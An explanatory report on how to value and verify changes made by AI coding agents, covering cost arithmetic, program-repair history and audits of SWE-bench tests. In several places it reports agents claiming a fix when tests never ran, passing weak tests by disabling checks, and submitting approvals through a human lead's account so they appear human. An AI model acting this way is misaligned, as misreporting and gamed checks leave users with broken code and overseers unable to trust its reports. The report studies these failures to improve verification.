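# Measuring the usefulness of AI coding agents when their output is unverified

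## What a coding agent hands over, and what it means to verify it

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and submits changes to the software with little or no step-by-step direction. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. Some companies already depend on such systems for most of their code. At Anthropic, the model Claude writes about 80% of the code that enters the codebase, according to the company's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) sampled 3,100 blog articles and forum threads by programmers. A common complaint was that agents produce code faster than people can review it.

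A team in that position has a growing number of changes that may or may not be correct, and has to decide what they are worth. That depends on what the agent delivered and what anyone did to check whether it works.

### One task, from request to release

In an invented example, an online shop keeps its code in a repository, a shared store of the program's files and the history of every edit. Someone opens an issue, a written request attached to the repository: "Delivery costs £4. Orders of £50 or more ship free." They assign it to a coding agent.

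The agent works in a loop, which Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. An agent told to fix failing tests might run the tests, read the error output, find, read and edit the relevant files, and then run the tests again. A test is a small program that feeds the code an input and compares the result with an expected value, and a test suite is a collection of tests. All this happens on a branch, a parallel version of the code where edits don't change the main version. GitHub gives its Copilot agent a temporary development environment, where it can also run linters, programs that flag suspicious or untidy code.

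In the shop's repository the agent finds the checkout code and writes this:

```python
def delivery_fee(total):
    return 0 if total > 50 else 4
```

The agent adds three tests, which check that delivery costs £4 for orders of £20 and £49.99 and is free for an order of £80. All three pass, and the agent stops.

The programmer Simon Willison describes agents as carrying on until they reach a "loosely defined" done state or get stuck. In the ordinary mode that Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes, the agent stops when the model judges that it has finished, and the user gets back something the agent "believes works". Users can set a firmer condition, such as a number of tests passed, which a second model checks each time the agent tries to stop.

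A person receives a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch's edits into the main codebase. It contains the diff (the lines added and removed) and a written summary. The whole submission is called a change, or a patch in research on benchmarks and program repair. Only the code in the diff will run for customers. The summary is a claim about that code, and in this case it correctly states that all tests pass.

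The repository's own controls come next. A server reruns the automated checks, a reviewer approves the change, and a maintainer, who decides what enters the codebase, merges it. Release to users is a further step. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, documents the whole path at Bashi AI, a London startup where agents write most of the code. In twelve weeks the team merged 786 pull requests and made five production releases. People may also revise a change before it is merged, so the merged code can differ from what the agent submitted. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a finding by Watanabe and colleagues that maintainers merged most pull requests from Claude Code, but nearly half only after human revision.

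Suppose the shop's reviewer sees a single line and passing checks, approves the change, and the shop releases it. The next customer whose basket comes to exactly £50 pays £4 for delivery, because the code waives the fee only above £50 and the request was to waive it at £50 or more. The change is now an escaped error, which is a wrong change that someone accepted.

### What "unverified" covers

Output is unverified when nobody has confirmed that it is correct with a check independent of the agent. An unverified change may still be correct. The term covers three different situations.

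In the simplest cases, nobody ran the code. This can happen even with agents that routinely run tests, because a requested test run may not exercise the code. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a repair to Django, a widely used web framework, in which the agent used a name it had never imported. The test runner could not start without the edited function, so it crashed before reaching either of the two requested tests, but the agent still reported a fix. Bashi AI had a related problem when a merge script read the wrong status field and logged four merges as having passed their checks, although three had failed and the fourth had no run before the merge.

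Other code has been run only against the agent's own tests. If the shop's agent had taken "£50 or more" to mean "more than £50", it would have written both the function and the tests from that misreading. Even if it had added a fourth test, expecting a £4 fee on an order of exactly £50, that test would have passed. Such tests can catch code that doesn't do what the agent intended, but they are unlikely to catch a misunderstanding of what the person wanted.

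The hardest situation to detect is approval by someone who did not read the change. From 3 October 2026, each of the 263 merges by people's accounts into Bashi AI's main branch had a valid approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only such approval was one that a coding agent had submitted through the technical lead's account, and GitHub recorded it as the lead's own. Manji, the lead, had made some of these decisions personally and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which, so nobody can now tell who decided any given one. GitHub has a rule for a related case. If a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the change does not count, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*.

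Public counts of how often agents' changes are merged unread seem contradictory at first, and the true rate is uncertain. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in public repositories with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. It found no recorded review on 61.4%, and AI systems were the only reviewers on 58.8% of the rest. In Agarwal and colleagues' sample of agents' merged pull requests, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for code by people.

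Differences in samples and denominators explain some of the gap, and definitions also matter. In 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the developer who started the agent was the only person to examine the change. Agarwal and colleagues show that the rate of independent review for agents' work is above or below the human rate depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer. Human pull requests often go unreviewed too. In repositories that had pull requests from both, Duma and colleagues found no review on 28.9% of the agents' and 34.5% of the humans'. None of these figures measures whether anyone read the change, since a person can study one without leaving a trace or approve one they never opened.

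Some developers choose not to read the code an agent writes. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) defines this practice, vibe coding, as describing what one wants in ordinary language and judging the result by running it. Its most extreme example is a developer who ran about a hundred agents at once on a single codebase and did not stop to read what they wrote. Running a program is an independent check, so this output is partly verified, but only for what the person happened to try.

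### Plausible and correct

The shop's function is a plausible change, meaning that it passes the available checks and looks right. A correct change does what was asked in all the cases that matter and breaks nothing else. Researchers drew this distinction in automated program repair, a field that was building bug-fixing programs well before language models could write usable code. The leading design, generate-and-validate, started from a program with a known defect and a test suite in which at least one test failed because of it. The system generated many small edits and kept any that made the whole suite pass. For years researchers counted those edits as successes, and *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) notes that they seldom checked in their experiments whether the patches did what the developers intended.

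Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the published patches of three such systems, GenProg, RSRepair and AE. They applied each patch, rebuilt the program, ran it on the original test inputs and checked the outputs against the correct ones. They then studied every patch that passed this check.

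| System | Defects attempted | Reported as fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |

Two separate faults produced these drops. Faulty measurement caused the fall from "reported" to "plausible", as many patches gave wrong outputs on the inputs they had supposedly handled. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which conventionally signals success, without checking the image. For the language PHP, the test script itself ran on the patched copy of PHP, so a patch that crashed PHP could register as a success.

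The plausible but incorrect patches passed tests that were working as designed. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion of functionality. If one test fails because of a faulty safety check and no test depends on that check working, removing the check makes the whole suite pass. In libtiff, such a removal reopened a security hole through which a remote attacker could run code. Qi and colleagues also tested Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, which equalled or beat all three of its predecessors. They then repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong, and after two more tests were added it produced none.

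Calling a patch wrong requires some way to judge what the program should do. Computer scientists call this an oracle, and it can be a test's expected value, another program, a specification or a person. Exit code 0 is also an oracle, but it shows almost nothing about whether the program's behaviour is right. Qi and colleagues wrote a new test to expose each wrong patch they analysed, and compared their judgements with the fixes that human developers had made. In the shop example, the oracle is the sentence in the issue, and the three tests cover only part of it.

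The 2015 systems searched blindly through small edits, so their failure rates don't tell us how often a present-day agent is wrong. But current agents can still produce incorrect patches that pass the tests. In another of Gao's Django cases, the task was to make an explicit "flush" command push waiting text out to the screen at once. An agent running a small open model made every write flush automatically but didn't fix the flush command itself. The patch passed the project's official test, which writes some text, flushes, writes again and then checks whether any flush has occurred. It also broke output channels that support writing but not flushing, which had worked until then. Gao picked such cases to explain a mechanism, so they don't show how often it occurs.

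Usage in research also remains loose. *Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches* (2025) assesses correctness by whether the code compiles and passes every test, though it accurately names the resulting score Plausible@1, the share of bugs for which the first patch does both. Benchmarks for coding agents commonly rely on the same kind of check.

### Four ways of checking, and why a pass is never the last word

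Running tests compares the program's output with an expected value on inputs that someone has chosen. Reading the code means following its logic and checking whether it matches the request. In the shop's case, the reader would have to notice that the code uses ">" where the request says "or more". Comparing with a reference program means running the change and a trusted version, perhaps the one it replaces, on the same inputs and looking for differences in their output. Proving against a specification means showing mathematically that the code meets a formal statement for every permitted input, for instance that the fee is zero exactly when the total is at least 50.

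A proof shows only that code meets its specification, and most software has no complete specification. *Smart Contract Repair* (2019) identifies this as the root problem, because tests describe the intended behaviour incompletely, so a patch that passes a test suite can still fail a test outside it.

Let T be any set of tests that leaves out at least one possible input, and let *f* be a function that passes all of them. For any input that T omits, there is a second function, *g*, that differs from *f* only on that input. Both functions pass every test, so the results cannot distinguish them, even though at most one is right about the omitted input. The shop's faulty line, which uses ">", and the correct version, which uses ">=", are such a pair because they differ only at £50. The flush patches in Django are a real example, since the faulty repair and a sound one had the same record on the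 official test.

Testing every input would avoid this problem, provided that each expected answer was right. This is feasible for the delivery fee, since order totals up to £10,000, counted in pence, make 1,000,001 cases, which a computer can run quickly. A second amount with the same range, such as a discount, raises that to about a trillion combinations. Most real changes also depend on stored data, timing and other people's software, and nobody can list the possible states of all three.

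Passing the tests still rules out every version of the function that would have failed one of them. How much that rules out depends on which inputs someone thought to try. One test at £50, with its expected answer taken from the issue, would have caught the shop's error. Similarly, an engineer at Bashi AI told Manji that review mattered when it tested a change against something outside the diff, "like boundary values".

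## Working out what an unchecked change is worth

The usefulness of a change is its net value, which is the benefit if it is correct minus the expected harm if it is wrong and the effort of finding out. Nobody knows whether an unverified change is correct, so its value has to be an average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Other quantities, such as activity, are easier to collect but can rise while net value falls. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) cites a study of 806 open-source projects that adopted the coding agent Cursor. In the first month, their developers added 281% more lines of code than before, but the increase had faded after two months. That count includes both correct and incorrect lines, and someone has to check them all.

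Speed is a similarly flawed measure, because skipping checks saves time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a brief that takes ninety minutes to write by hand. One compares the draft with its sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it after six minutes with the errors still in it, so the second analyst saves more time. Lijo finds the same pattern in an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who deliberately chose a task that the AI model did badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes on average, against 37.7 for those without AI, but only 60% got the right answer, against 84.5%. Lijo calculates that using the AI saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes.

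Satisfaction is even weaker evidence. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) watched 21 programmers use an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed. Afterwards, 17 agreed that it had made them faster. Nobody worked without Copilot, so the study can't show whether they were right.

### The calculation

Five quantities are enough for a first estimate:

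- p is the chance that the change is correct.
- V is its value if it is correct.
- L is the loss if someone accepts it and it is wrong.
- c is the checking cost.
- d is the catch rate, the share of wrong changes that the check detects.

V, L and c must be in the same unit, here minutes of a developer's time. Discarding the change has a value of zero. The calculation excludes the time and money used to write the request and run the agent, because the team has already spent them when a change arrives, but they do matter to the earlier decision about whether to use an agent at all.

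A team that accepts the change unchecked gains V with probability p and loses L otherwise:

Value if accepted unchecked = pV − (1 − p)L

A team that checks first pays c every time. Correct changes pass and bring in V. The check catches a share d of the wrong ones, which the team discards at no further loss, and the rest get through:

Value if checked first = pV − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c

Accepting a change unchecked is better than discarding it when pV > (1 − p)L, where p is the probability that the change is correct, V is the gain from a correct change, and L is the loss from an incorrect one. Adding pL to both sides gives p(V + L) > L, so accepting is worthwhile only if p exceeds L/(V + L). If the loss equals the gain, the change needs a better than even chance of being correct. If the loss is five times the gain, that chance must be better than five in six.

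Subtracting the first formula from the second gives (1 − p)dL − c, the average gain from checking a change instead of accepting it unchecked. Checking is better when (1 − p)dL, the average loss that the check prevents, exceeds c. V drops out because both routes keep every correct change.

Checking a change is better than discarding it only when the second formula is positive, which happens when p exceeds ((1 − d)L + c)/(V + (1 − d)L).

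### Working it through

Suppose a correct change saves a developer two hours, so V is 120 minutes. Accepting a wrong change leads to ten hours of diagnosis, repair and dealing with customers, so L is 600 minutes. A 25-minute check catches 70% of wrong changes, so d is 0.7. These numbers are invented. In practice, a team has to estimate p from evidence such as test results and past error rates, and d by trying the check on changes already known to be wrong.

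If p is 0.8, the unchecked change is worth 96 − 120 = −24 minutes, so the team would do better to throw it away. Checking it first makes it worth 96 − 36 − 25 = 35 minutes. If the team accepted a hundred such changes unchecked, it would gain 9,600 minutes from the 80 correct ones and lose 12,000 on the other 20, a net loss of 2,400 minutes that a count of merged changes would not show.

If p is 0.95, the unchecked change is worth 84 minutes and the checked one 80, so the check takes slightly more time than it saves. The two values are equal when 1 − p is 25/(0.7 × 600), or about 0.06, so checking saves time overall only when p is below about 0.94.

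The answer depends heavily on L. The table keeps V, c and d the same and changes only the loss.

| Kind of change | L, in minutes | Discard if p is below | Check if p is between | Accept unchecked if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway script | 30 | 0.20 | never | 0.20 |
| Ordinary feature | 600 | 0.68 | 0.68 and 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Payment system | 6,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 and 0.994 | 0.994 |

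For the throwaway script, the check takes 25 minutes and can save at most dL, which is 21 minutes. For the payment system, a change with a 95% chance of being correct is worth −186 minutes unchecked and −1 minute checked, so the system needs a better check. One that took an hour and caught 95% of errors would make the same change worth 39 minutes.

A single company-wide rule, such as "a person reads every change" or "merge if the tests pass", will therefore be wrong for much of the work. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) proposes counting a change as output only once it passes the checks its risk calls for, which would be few checks for a documentation edit and many for code that handles payments. Bhati also warns against treating low spending on checks as a success, since a team can achieve it by skipping tests. The paper does not test these measures.

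L is usually the hardest quantity to estimate, but a rough range may be enough. With p at 0.8 and the other values as before, the best choice is to accept the change unchecked if L is below about 180 minutes, check it if L is between about 180 and 1,180 minutes, and discard it if L is higher. Lijo uses the same approach to compare whole ways of working by calculating the break-even defect cost, which is the time saved per task divided by the extra errors per task. A tool that saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if each extra error wastes less than 600 minutes.

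### An early version, from code suggestions

Researchers studied this trade-off before coding agents were widely used. In *Reading Between the Lines*, programmers worked with Copilot for up to about 20 minutes, then watched a recording of their session and labelled what they were doing at each point. Checking Copilot's suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity. Checking and editing combined took 34.3%.

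Copilot's logs left out much of this checking. They recorded when a suggestion appeared and when the programmer accepted it, but programmers often accepted code first and examined it later, for instance to see it with colour highlighting. For these suggestions, including the later checking raised the average checking time from 3.25 seconds to 15.21. Programmers went on to edit 53% of them, compared with 18% of the suggestions they had checked before accepting. An acceptance rate is therefore a poor guide to how much checking remains, and so is a merge rate if people merge first and read later.

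*When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023), by the same four researchers, turned these costs into a formula. Showing a suggestion costs the time to check it, plus the time to edit it if the programmer accepts it, or to write the code by hand if not. The suggestion is worth showing only if that total is less than the time to write the code without it. This gives a minimum chance of acceptance:

P* = (checking time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time)

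If checking a suggestion takes 10 seconds, writing the code takes 60, editing the suggestion takes 20, and there is no wait, then P* is 10/(60 − 20), or 25%. Showing a suggestion with a lower chance of acceptance wastes the programmer's time.

The best model for predicting checking time explained only 13% of its variation, so the researchers predicted acceptance alone. They also found that choosing suggestions by how likely programmers were to accept them could lower suggestion quality. The formula has no equivalent of L, and Mozannar and colleagues acknowledged in the earlier study that they had not accounted for long-term harms such as security flaws in accepted code.

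### How GDPval counts review and failed attempts

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) applied similar arithmetic to whole pieces of work in *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compared the models' work with human professionals' work without being told which was which. On the 220 public tasks, a professional took 404 minutes on average per task, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109. GPT-5 produced an attempt in about four and a half minutes.

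Dividing 404 by the model's time makes GPT-5 90 times faster than the professional. That figure assumes that someone can use every attempt as it stands without looking at it. The paper's second estimate has the professional ask the model once, review the result and do the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. If H is the professional's time, M the model's, R the review time and w the share of attempts that graders preferred to the human work, then:

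Expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

GPT-5's w was 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. Working without AI takes 404 minutes, so using GPT-5 is 1.12 times as fast.

The saving per task, wH − R − M, is about 44 minutes. This matches the formula for a checked change, with p = w, V = H, and c = R + M (review time plus model time). The catch rate is 1, so no bad work gets through and the L term drops out.

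In the third estimate, the professional keeps asking for new attempts, reviewing each, until one is good enough.

| Model | Preferred to human work | Speed-up, model time only | Speed-up, one try, then redo | Speed-up, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

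GPT-4o is the fastest model when only the model's own time is counted, but the slowest when the estimate includes review, with either one try or repeated tries. Reviewing a model's output takes 27% as long as doing the task, so a model has to succeed a little more than 27% of the time before trying it saves any time. GPT-4o fell well short of that, needing eight attempts on average for one success, with a review after each. By the same method, GPT-5 is 474 times cheaper than doing the task without a model when only model costs are counted, 1.18 times cheaper with one try, and 1.63 times cheaper with repeated tries.

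Several of the assumptions are debatable. The repeated-tries estimate gives every attempt the same chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues say this is too harsh on the models, because a professional would improve the prompt and get quicker at reviewing. But the assumption may instead be too generous, since a model that fails a task once may be unable to do it at all. Requiring an attempt to beat the human's work is also strict. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing attempts, they most often called them "acceptable but subpar".

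Lijo therefore replaces the single estimate with a range. GPT-5's one-try speed-up is 1.12 if every rejected attempt needs a full redo, and 3.56 if every attempt is usable or trivial to fix. A better or faster model would barely raise the upper figure, because the 109 minutes of review alone limit the speed-up to about 3.7.

### What the simple model leaves out

The basic formula gives no value to wrong changes that the check catches, but a developer will often repair them. If the repair takes r minutes and r is less than V, each caught change is worth V − r instead of nothing. With a 40-minute repair and p at 0.8, the value of the checked change in the worked example rises from 35 minutes to about 46. Checking also stays worthwhile at slightly higher values of p, up to about 0.947.

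Checks also reject correct changes, because a test may be wrong or a reviewer may misread the code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* treats an AI reviewer as usable only if it rejects broken patches without rejecting good ones. If a check rejects a share f of correct changes, the team loses an average of pfV per change. With f at 10% and p at 0.8, the value of a checked change falls from 35 minutes to about 25. The loss grows as agents improve, because more of the changes being checked are correct. In the example, checking stops being worthwhile when p reaches about 0.91 instead of 0.94.

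Some changes also take more effort to check than others. *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues, reports that agents' successful patches on a benchmark of real GitHub issues were consistently longer than the reference patches, which leaves more to read. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 33,707 pull requests by agents and found that 28.3% merged instantly, while others needed long exchanges or ended with the agent abandoning the work. An instant merge may mean that a change was easy to check, or that nobody checked it. Simple features such as patch size and file type helped predict which pull requests would take the most effort, and a model that flagged 20% of all the pull requests could pick out 69% of those.

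A larger omission is that the person who decides whether to check may not bear the whole loss. Suppose the developer bears only a tenth of L, and colleagues and customers bear the rest. At a p of 0.8, checking saves the developer 8.4 minutes on average but takes 25, so the developer is better off skipping it. The team as a whole loses an average of 59 minutes each time the developer does so. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) proves a general version of this result, in which access to AI makes some workers less valuable to their employer even though everyone acts rationally. It also shows that a small difference in how well two people spot errors can lead one to check and the other to accept everything. These results are mathematical and don't show how common this is.

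Outside contributors to a project may bear neither c nor L, so they can gain from submitting any change that has some chance of being right, while the maintainers have to review it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 software practitioners, argues that projects should make the demands on reviewers visible before generated changes take up their time.

Rare, very large losses cause a different problem, because L is an average. If 99 of every 100 escaped errors lose the team an hour and the other loses it 900 hours, the average is about 600 minutes, as in the example. A team that has seen 30 escaped errors has a 74% chance of having seen only one-hour errors. If so, it would set L at 60 and accept changes unchecked at a p of 0.8, expecting to gain 84 minutes on each but losing 24 on average. Even a correct average can mislead a company that could not survive the 900-hour error.

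Patwardhan and colleagues say that their estimates leave out catastrophic mistakes. Experts put roughly 3% of their ratings of GPT-5's losing attempts in that category, which includes work that would be harmful or dangerously wrong if used. If one such mistake got past review in every 200 tasks and led to more than about 147 hours of lost time, it would cancel the saving of 44 minutes per task.

All of these calculations also depend on the team's estimate of p. Lijo tested how a bad estimate affected an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked financial briefs after Lijo had planted a wrong figure in 30% of them. When the reviewer was given the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When its instructions gave the rate as 3%, it skipped most of the checks, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. Under the time values set in the experiment, the skipped checks saved 21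 minutes per brief, but the resulting errors lost 135 minutes per brief. The test covered one model on one kind of task and did not measure how people respond to a bad estimate.

Good evidence that p is high takes a lot of checking. Under a standard statistical rule that Lijo applies, a team can be 95% confident that an error rate is below some limit if it audits about three divided by that limit changes and finds no errors. In the example, the team would need about 50 correct changes in a row on similar work to justify accepting ordinary features unchecked, and about 500 for the payment system. It could not use the 25-minute check to establish that record, because the check passes 30% of wrong changes.

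## What a passed test suite shows

Test results are usually the easiest evidence to get about p, the chance that a change is correct. Researchers collect them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. The best-known benchmark for coding agents is SWE-bench, released in 2023. Its main score is the test pass rate, the share of tasks on which the agent's change passes a fixed set of tests.

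### How SWE-bench scores a change

SWE-bench contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task comes from a merged pull request that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. In 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 that seemed to have clear descriptions and fair tests. AI companies then widely used this subset, SWE-bench Verified, to compare their models.

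One task comes from seaborn, a chart-drawing library with a curve-fitting function that couldn't handle missing data. Scoring an agent on it takes five steps:

1. The agent receives the issue and the project's code from just before the fix. It does not receive the developer's own fix, which researchers call the gold patch or reference patch, or the tests that came with it.
2. The agent edits the code and submits a patch.
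3. The scoring program applies that patch to a fresh copy of the old code and adds the developer's new and changed tests.
4. The program runs the test files that the developer's pull request had changed. Some of the tests failed on the old code and must now pass, which is evidence that the agent fixed the issue. Others passed on the old code and must still pass, which is evidence that the agent broke nothing else.
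5. A parser, a small program that extracts information from text, reads the results from the log. The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passed.

An agent scores 80% if its changes for 400 of the 500 past issues pass the tests that developers wrote for their own fixes. This doesn't mean that the agent can do 80% of software work, or that maintainers would merge those changes. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that nearly half the tasks come from Django, and that the reviewers thought an experienced engineer could complete about 90% of the 500 in under an hour. The score also depends on the tools and instructions given to the model. Claude 3.7's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom set of these.

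A pass rate measures correctness only if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes the tests and every other solution fails. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) sets out this standard for benchmark tasks. Real tests reject some correct solutions and accept some incorrect ones.

### Wrong changes that pass

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) re-examined the 877 passing patches that three agents produced on SWE-bench Verified in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* The researchers ran each project's whole test suite, because the official scoring runs only the test files that the developer changed. This exposed 68 patches (7.8%) that broke something the developer's fix had not. Removing them lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 percentage points on average.

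The researchers then built PatchDiff, a tool that looks for differences in behaviour between an agent's patch and the developer's. It finds functions that lead to the edited code and uses a language model to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It runs each such test 20 times on both versions to discard tests with inconsistent results. PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the patches, or 29.6%.

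A difference is not necessarily an error, so Wang and colleagues studied 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. One wrong patch was for SymPy, a mathematics library. In one mode, SymPy rejected ordinary points with an error about imaginary coordinates. The agent turned off the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode, so SymPy then accepted points it should have rejected. A decade earlier, GenProg's patches had passed weak tests in much the same way, by removing functionality.

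They could not decide about the other 51. In one case, an agent's patch fixed a crash that occurred when saving a chart, but it left part of the chart object empty on reloading. The developer's patch kept that part available. The issue didn't specify either behaviour.

From this sample, the researchers estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by about 6 points. The 11% estimate counts none of the undecided patches as wrong. Counting all of them as wrong would raise it to about 31%.

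In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests, ran them on both the agents' patches and the developers', and reviewed the discrepancies by hand. They found weak tests in 26 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and on those tasks 92 of the 584 passing patches were wrong. For example, seaborn's original test used only data with both coordinates missing, and one agent's patch passed it but crashed when a single coordinate was missing.

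The scoring program was also faulty because its parser misread some logs. For one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. A corrected parser exposed 79 wrong patches that had counted as passes. With both corrections, the two leading agents on the December 2024 leaderboard tied at 53.6%, down from 55.0% and 54.2%.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report the largest estimate in *SWE-ABS*, a later project with the same lead author. They had a language model write tests for code near the fix that the existing tests never ran. They also had a model produce faulty versions of the developer's fix that still passed, then added tests to reject them. The strengthened tests rejected 19.8% of the top 30 agents' patches that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

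Some of those rejections are debatable. In one Django task, the developer's fix converted a database password to text before passing it to another program, but 25 patches skipped the conversion. The original test missed this because its password was already text, so the strengthened test used one that wasn't. The issue, at least in the paper's summary, doesn't mention such passwords, so a stricter reader might call these patches undecided. Language models also voted on which altered fixes were still correct, although the method loosens any test that rejects a fix the models consider equivalent.

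### Correct changes that fail

Two audits by OpenAI looked for tasks that were unfair to agents. The first, reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covered the 138 of the 500 Verified tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of these tasks.

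The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required particular implementation details. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the issue, so a correct fix that uses a different one fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description left out. One SymPy pull request had fixed three issues, and its tests covered all three, but the description included only one.

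OpenAI chose to audit tasks that its model often failed, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and OpenAI did not audit 362 of the 500. Even so, 16.4% is more than the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated in 2025 after checking 40 of the tasks that none of five leading agents had solved.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-Bench with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of these broken. Human engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken. These are 27.4% and 34.1% of all tasks, which OpenAI summarises as about 30%. Both percentages assume that the 445 tasks the filter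 did not flag are sound.

This audit also found tests that were too weak. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI says the overly strict tests arose because developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one particular change, not every possible solution.

The same problem affects the tasks that developers use to train agents. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit in which two AI models reviewed 2,265 tasks from the SWE-Gym training set and concluded that the tests for 1,091 of them rejected a valid alternative fix. Each of these verdicts required a fix that failed the tests when run, but the models themselves judged whether that fix was reasonable.

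### Where the benchmarks stand now

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 because of the flawed tests and because leading models had memorised some solutions. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew that recommendation after the July audit.

SWE-Bench Pro Verified, one of two repaired versions of SWE-Bench Pro, revises 102 tasks. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), 75 of those needed revision because their tests enforced details that the task did not specify.

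The more extensive repair is SWE-Bench Pro V2, from Scale AI and Reflection AI. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89. In 247 of these 480 tasks, the main defect was in the grading setup or environment, and in 141 it was a test that required something the instructions never stated. To check a rewritten instruction, they gave it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, and kept it only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. They also cut off agents' internet access to stop them from looking up fixes, and graded each patch in a clean environment to stop them from interfering with the grading.

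Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new version, and the lowest-scoring of the eleven systems tested passes 87.2%. The best agents now score too close to the maximum for the full set to separate them well, though scores on a harder subset of 51 tasks range from 52.9% to 98.0% across the eleven systems.

A 99.4% pass rate also doesn't mean that 99.4% of the changes are correct. The repairs did much more to stop tests from rejecting correct changes than to stop them from accepting wrong ones. Of the tasks whose main defect was weak tests, the team dropped 33 and added a single assertion to one other. Yu and colleagues had strengthened the tests for about half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and for a comparable share of 150 tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro. Nobody appears to have tried this on V2.

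### Turning a pass into a probability

Imperfect tests still provide evidence, and we can calculate how much with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. It uses three quantities from the earlier cost model: p, the chance, before testing, that a change is correct; f, the share of correct changes that the tests reject; and d, the share of wrong changes that they reject.

P(correct, given a pass) = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

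The top line is the share of all changes that are correct and pass. The bottom line is the share that pass, whether correct or not.

Suppose 60% of an agent's changes are correct, and 97% of correct changes and 30% of wrong ones pass the test suite. Out of 100 changes, an average of 58.2 correct ones and 12 wrong ones pass, for a total of 70.2. A pass therefore raises the chance that a change is correct from 60% to 83% (58.2/70.2), but about one in six passing changes is still wrong.

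The table changes only the share of wrong changes that pass.

| Wrong changes that pass | Test pass rate | Chance that a passing change is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60.2% | 97% |
| 10% | 62.2% | 94% |
| 30% | 70.2% | 83% |
| 50% | 78.2% | 74% |
| 97% | 97.0% | 60% |

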